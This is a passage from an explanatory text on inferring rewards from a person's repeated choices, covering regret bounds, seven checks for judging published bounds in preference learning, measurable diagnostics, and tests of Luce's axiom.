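| A sixth option was never on the menu | None | None |

Cutting the bound from 0.14 to 0.05 takes about seven times as much data, because the error in the frequencies shrinks like 1/√n. The fourth row covers the case where the person repeats each decision ten times, so 1,000 choices contain only 100 independent ones.

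If the human model is wrong, its error adds to the sampling error by the triangle inequality, so δ becomes 0.057 + 0.05 = 0.107. More choices reduce only the sampling error, so the bound from the favourite's share can never fall below 0.12. If the runner-up's share is used as well, about 8,500 choices would still prove that the regret is zero, because the favourite leads by 0.139, more than twice the model error. If the model error were above 0.069, no amount of data would bring either bound to zero.

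Halving β doubles both the bound and the inferred reward range, so the loss is at most 14% of that range in either case.

The choices give no bound for a sixth option that the person never saw, since it could have any reward. If an option was on the menu every time and the person never chose it, the probability of choosing it is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence, so it is clearly worse than the favourite.

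Knowing the range of possible rewards would limit how much better the unseen sixth option could be. Suppose the analyst knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the record, the favourite beats the least popular option by at least (1/2) log(0.364/0.114) = 0.58, so the favourite is worth at least 0.58 and the sixth option can be better by at most 0.42. Direct comparisons would help more. If the person compares the sixth option with the favourite 200 times and picks each 100 times, the sixth can be better by at most 0.17, again with 95% confidence.

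### Seven checks for a published bound

The first step is to replace every symbol in the bound with a number, including the constants that O notation omits. These checks then catch the most common faults.

1. Compare the bound with the reward range. A bound above the largest possible loss rules nothing out. Proposition 5 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is an example. For the five options, it limits the error in each reward to 2.7 after 1,000 choices, even if the person knows their own preferences perfectly, but the rewards span only 1. If a bound covers the total over T rounds, divide it by T before comparing.

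2. Look at what the left-hand side measures. If it contains a distance between R̂ and R* but no policy, it bounds reward error. Converting this to regret can add a factor of 2, and a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in sequential tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list regret for Boltzmann learners as an open problem, although the basic inequality turns Proposition 5 into a regret bound from the point where the person has tried every option. The open part is whether one can achieve the rate they conjecture, which has no factor for the rarest option.

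3. Find out where the coverage constant comes from. A sign of trouble is an assumption that someone knows it. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025), for example, assumes a known upper limit on the density ratio between an optimal policy and the data. If the real constant is 100 times the assumed one, a bound proportional to its square root is ten times too small.

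4. Look for β. If it is missing, the proof has probably set it to 1, and the regret is in units of 1/β. For a single menu, dividing the bound by the inferred reward range removes the problem.

5. Identify the comparator and the objective. In the five-option example, the person's own habit earns 0.74 on average. An assistant that always picks the second option earns 0.8, so it has negative regret against the habit but still loses 0.2 against the best option. A KL penalty can hide a similar loss, as it did for the assistant that learned the canteen customer's habit. The reverse also happens. Kang shows that penalised regret equals λ times the KL divergence from the learned policy to the best penalised one, so it can remain positive after the learner has found the best option.

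6. Look for constants that are exponential in the reward range, such as exp(B) or 1/c. With β = 1, exp(B) is the odds in the most lopsided comparison, so the analyst can get a rough value from the data. Chen and colleagues point out that one answer from a language model often beats another almost every time. If the odds are 999 to 1, a factor of exp(2B) is about a million, and a bound that shrinks like 1/√n needs a trillion comparisons to make up for it.

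7. Check where the test data come from. Accuracy on a held-out part of the training set measures error under the training distribution, which the optimised policy may leave. A better test asks people to compare the optimised policy's own outputs with good alternatives.

The bound of Wu and colleagues, which grows only like log T, shows why the fifth and sixth checks should be done together. With five options and a uniform reference policy, keeping the reward lost to the KL penalty below 0.05 requires λ to be about 0.031. At that value, the factor exp(1/λ) in the bound is about 10¹⁴. By comparison, the simple calculation above guarantees a regret of at most 0.05 after 7,200 choices.

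The version for general preferences measures how well a policy scores against its worst opponent, compared with an equilibrium policy, so it may not limit the loss in true reward at all.

### What the analyst can measure

| Quantity | Can the analyst measure it? |
|---|---|
| Number of choices and observed frequencies | Yes |
| Distance of the chosen policy from the data | Yes, if both sets of probabilities are known, as with a language model and its reference model |
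| Independence of the choices | Partly, by looking for runs and trends |
| β | Only with feedback on a known reward, and then only by assuming that β stays the same elsewhere |
| Reward range | The data give a lower limit, but an upper limit for unseen options is an assumption |
| Coverage of the best policy | No, because the best policy is unknown |
| Distance between real choices and the Boltzmann model | Only in part |

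*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests approximate diagnostics for coverage. The first trains a classifier to distinguish recorded state-action pairs from those that a candidate policy would produce in a learned model of the environment. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier assigns a 99% probability that a pair came from the policy, the density ratio of policy to data at that pair is about 99. Another diagnostic uses ridge leverage scores, which are close to 1 when few other data points give information about the same combination of features. The classifier can only test policies the analyst has already thought of, and its output also depends on the learned model.

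The last row of the table matters most for the five-option bound. As with the curry queue, a record from a single menu can't reveal this error, because the Boltzmann model fits the record perfectly.

Choices from a second menu can test Luce's axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. The record has 282 choices of the second option and 155 of the third, so under the axiom the person should pick the second 64.5% of the time when offered only those two. If the analyst collects 1,000 such choices, the difference between the predicted and observed rates has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. A standard test would therefore miss a real deviation of five points about half the time.

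Testing the axiom in general is much harder. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that the worst-case number of choices needed grows at least like √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the menus under test. For every possible menu from 20 options, √d is about 3,200, and for 40 options it is about 4.7 million. If the test covers only pairs, √d grows roughly in proportion to the number of options. These are lower limits, and a practical test may need more. Every menu also needs some data, because the person might violate the axiom only on menus the analyst left out.

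A person's choices can pass the test even when the inferred rewards are wrong. If a long queue halves the odds of curry against every other dish on every menu, the person's choices obey Luce's axiom exactly, but the assistant underestimates how much they like curry by log(2)/β.
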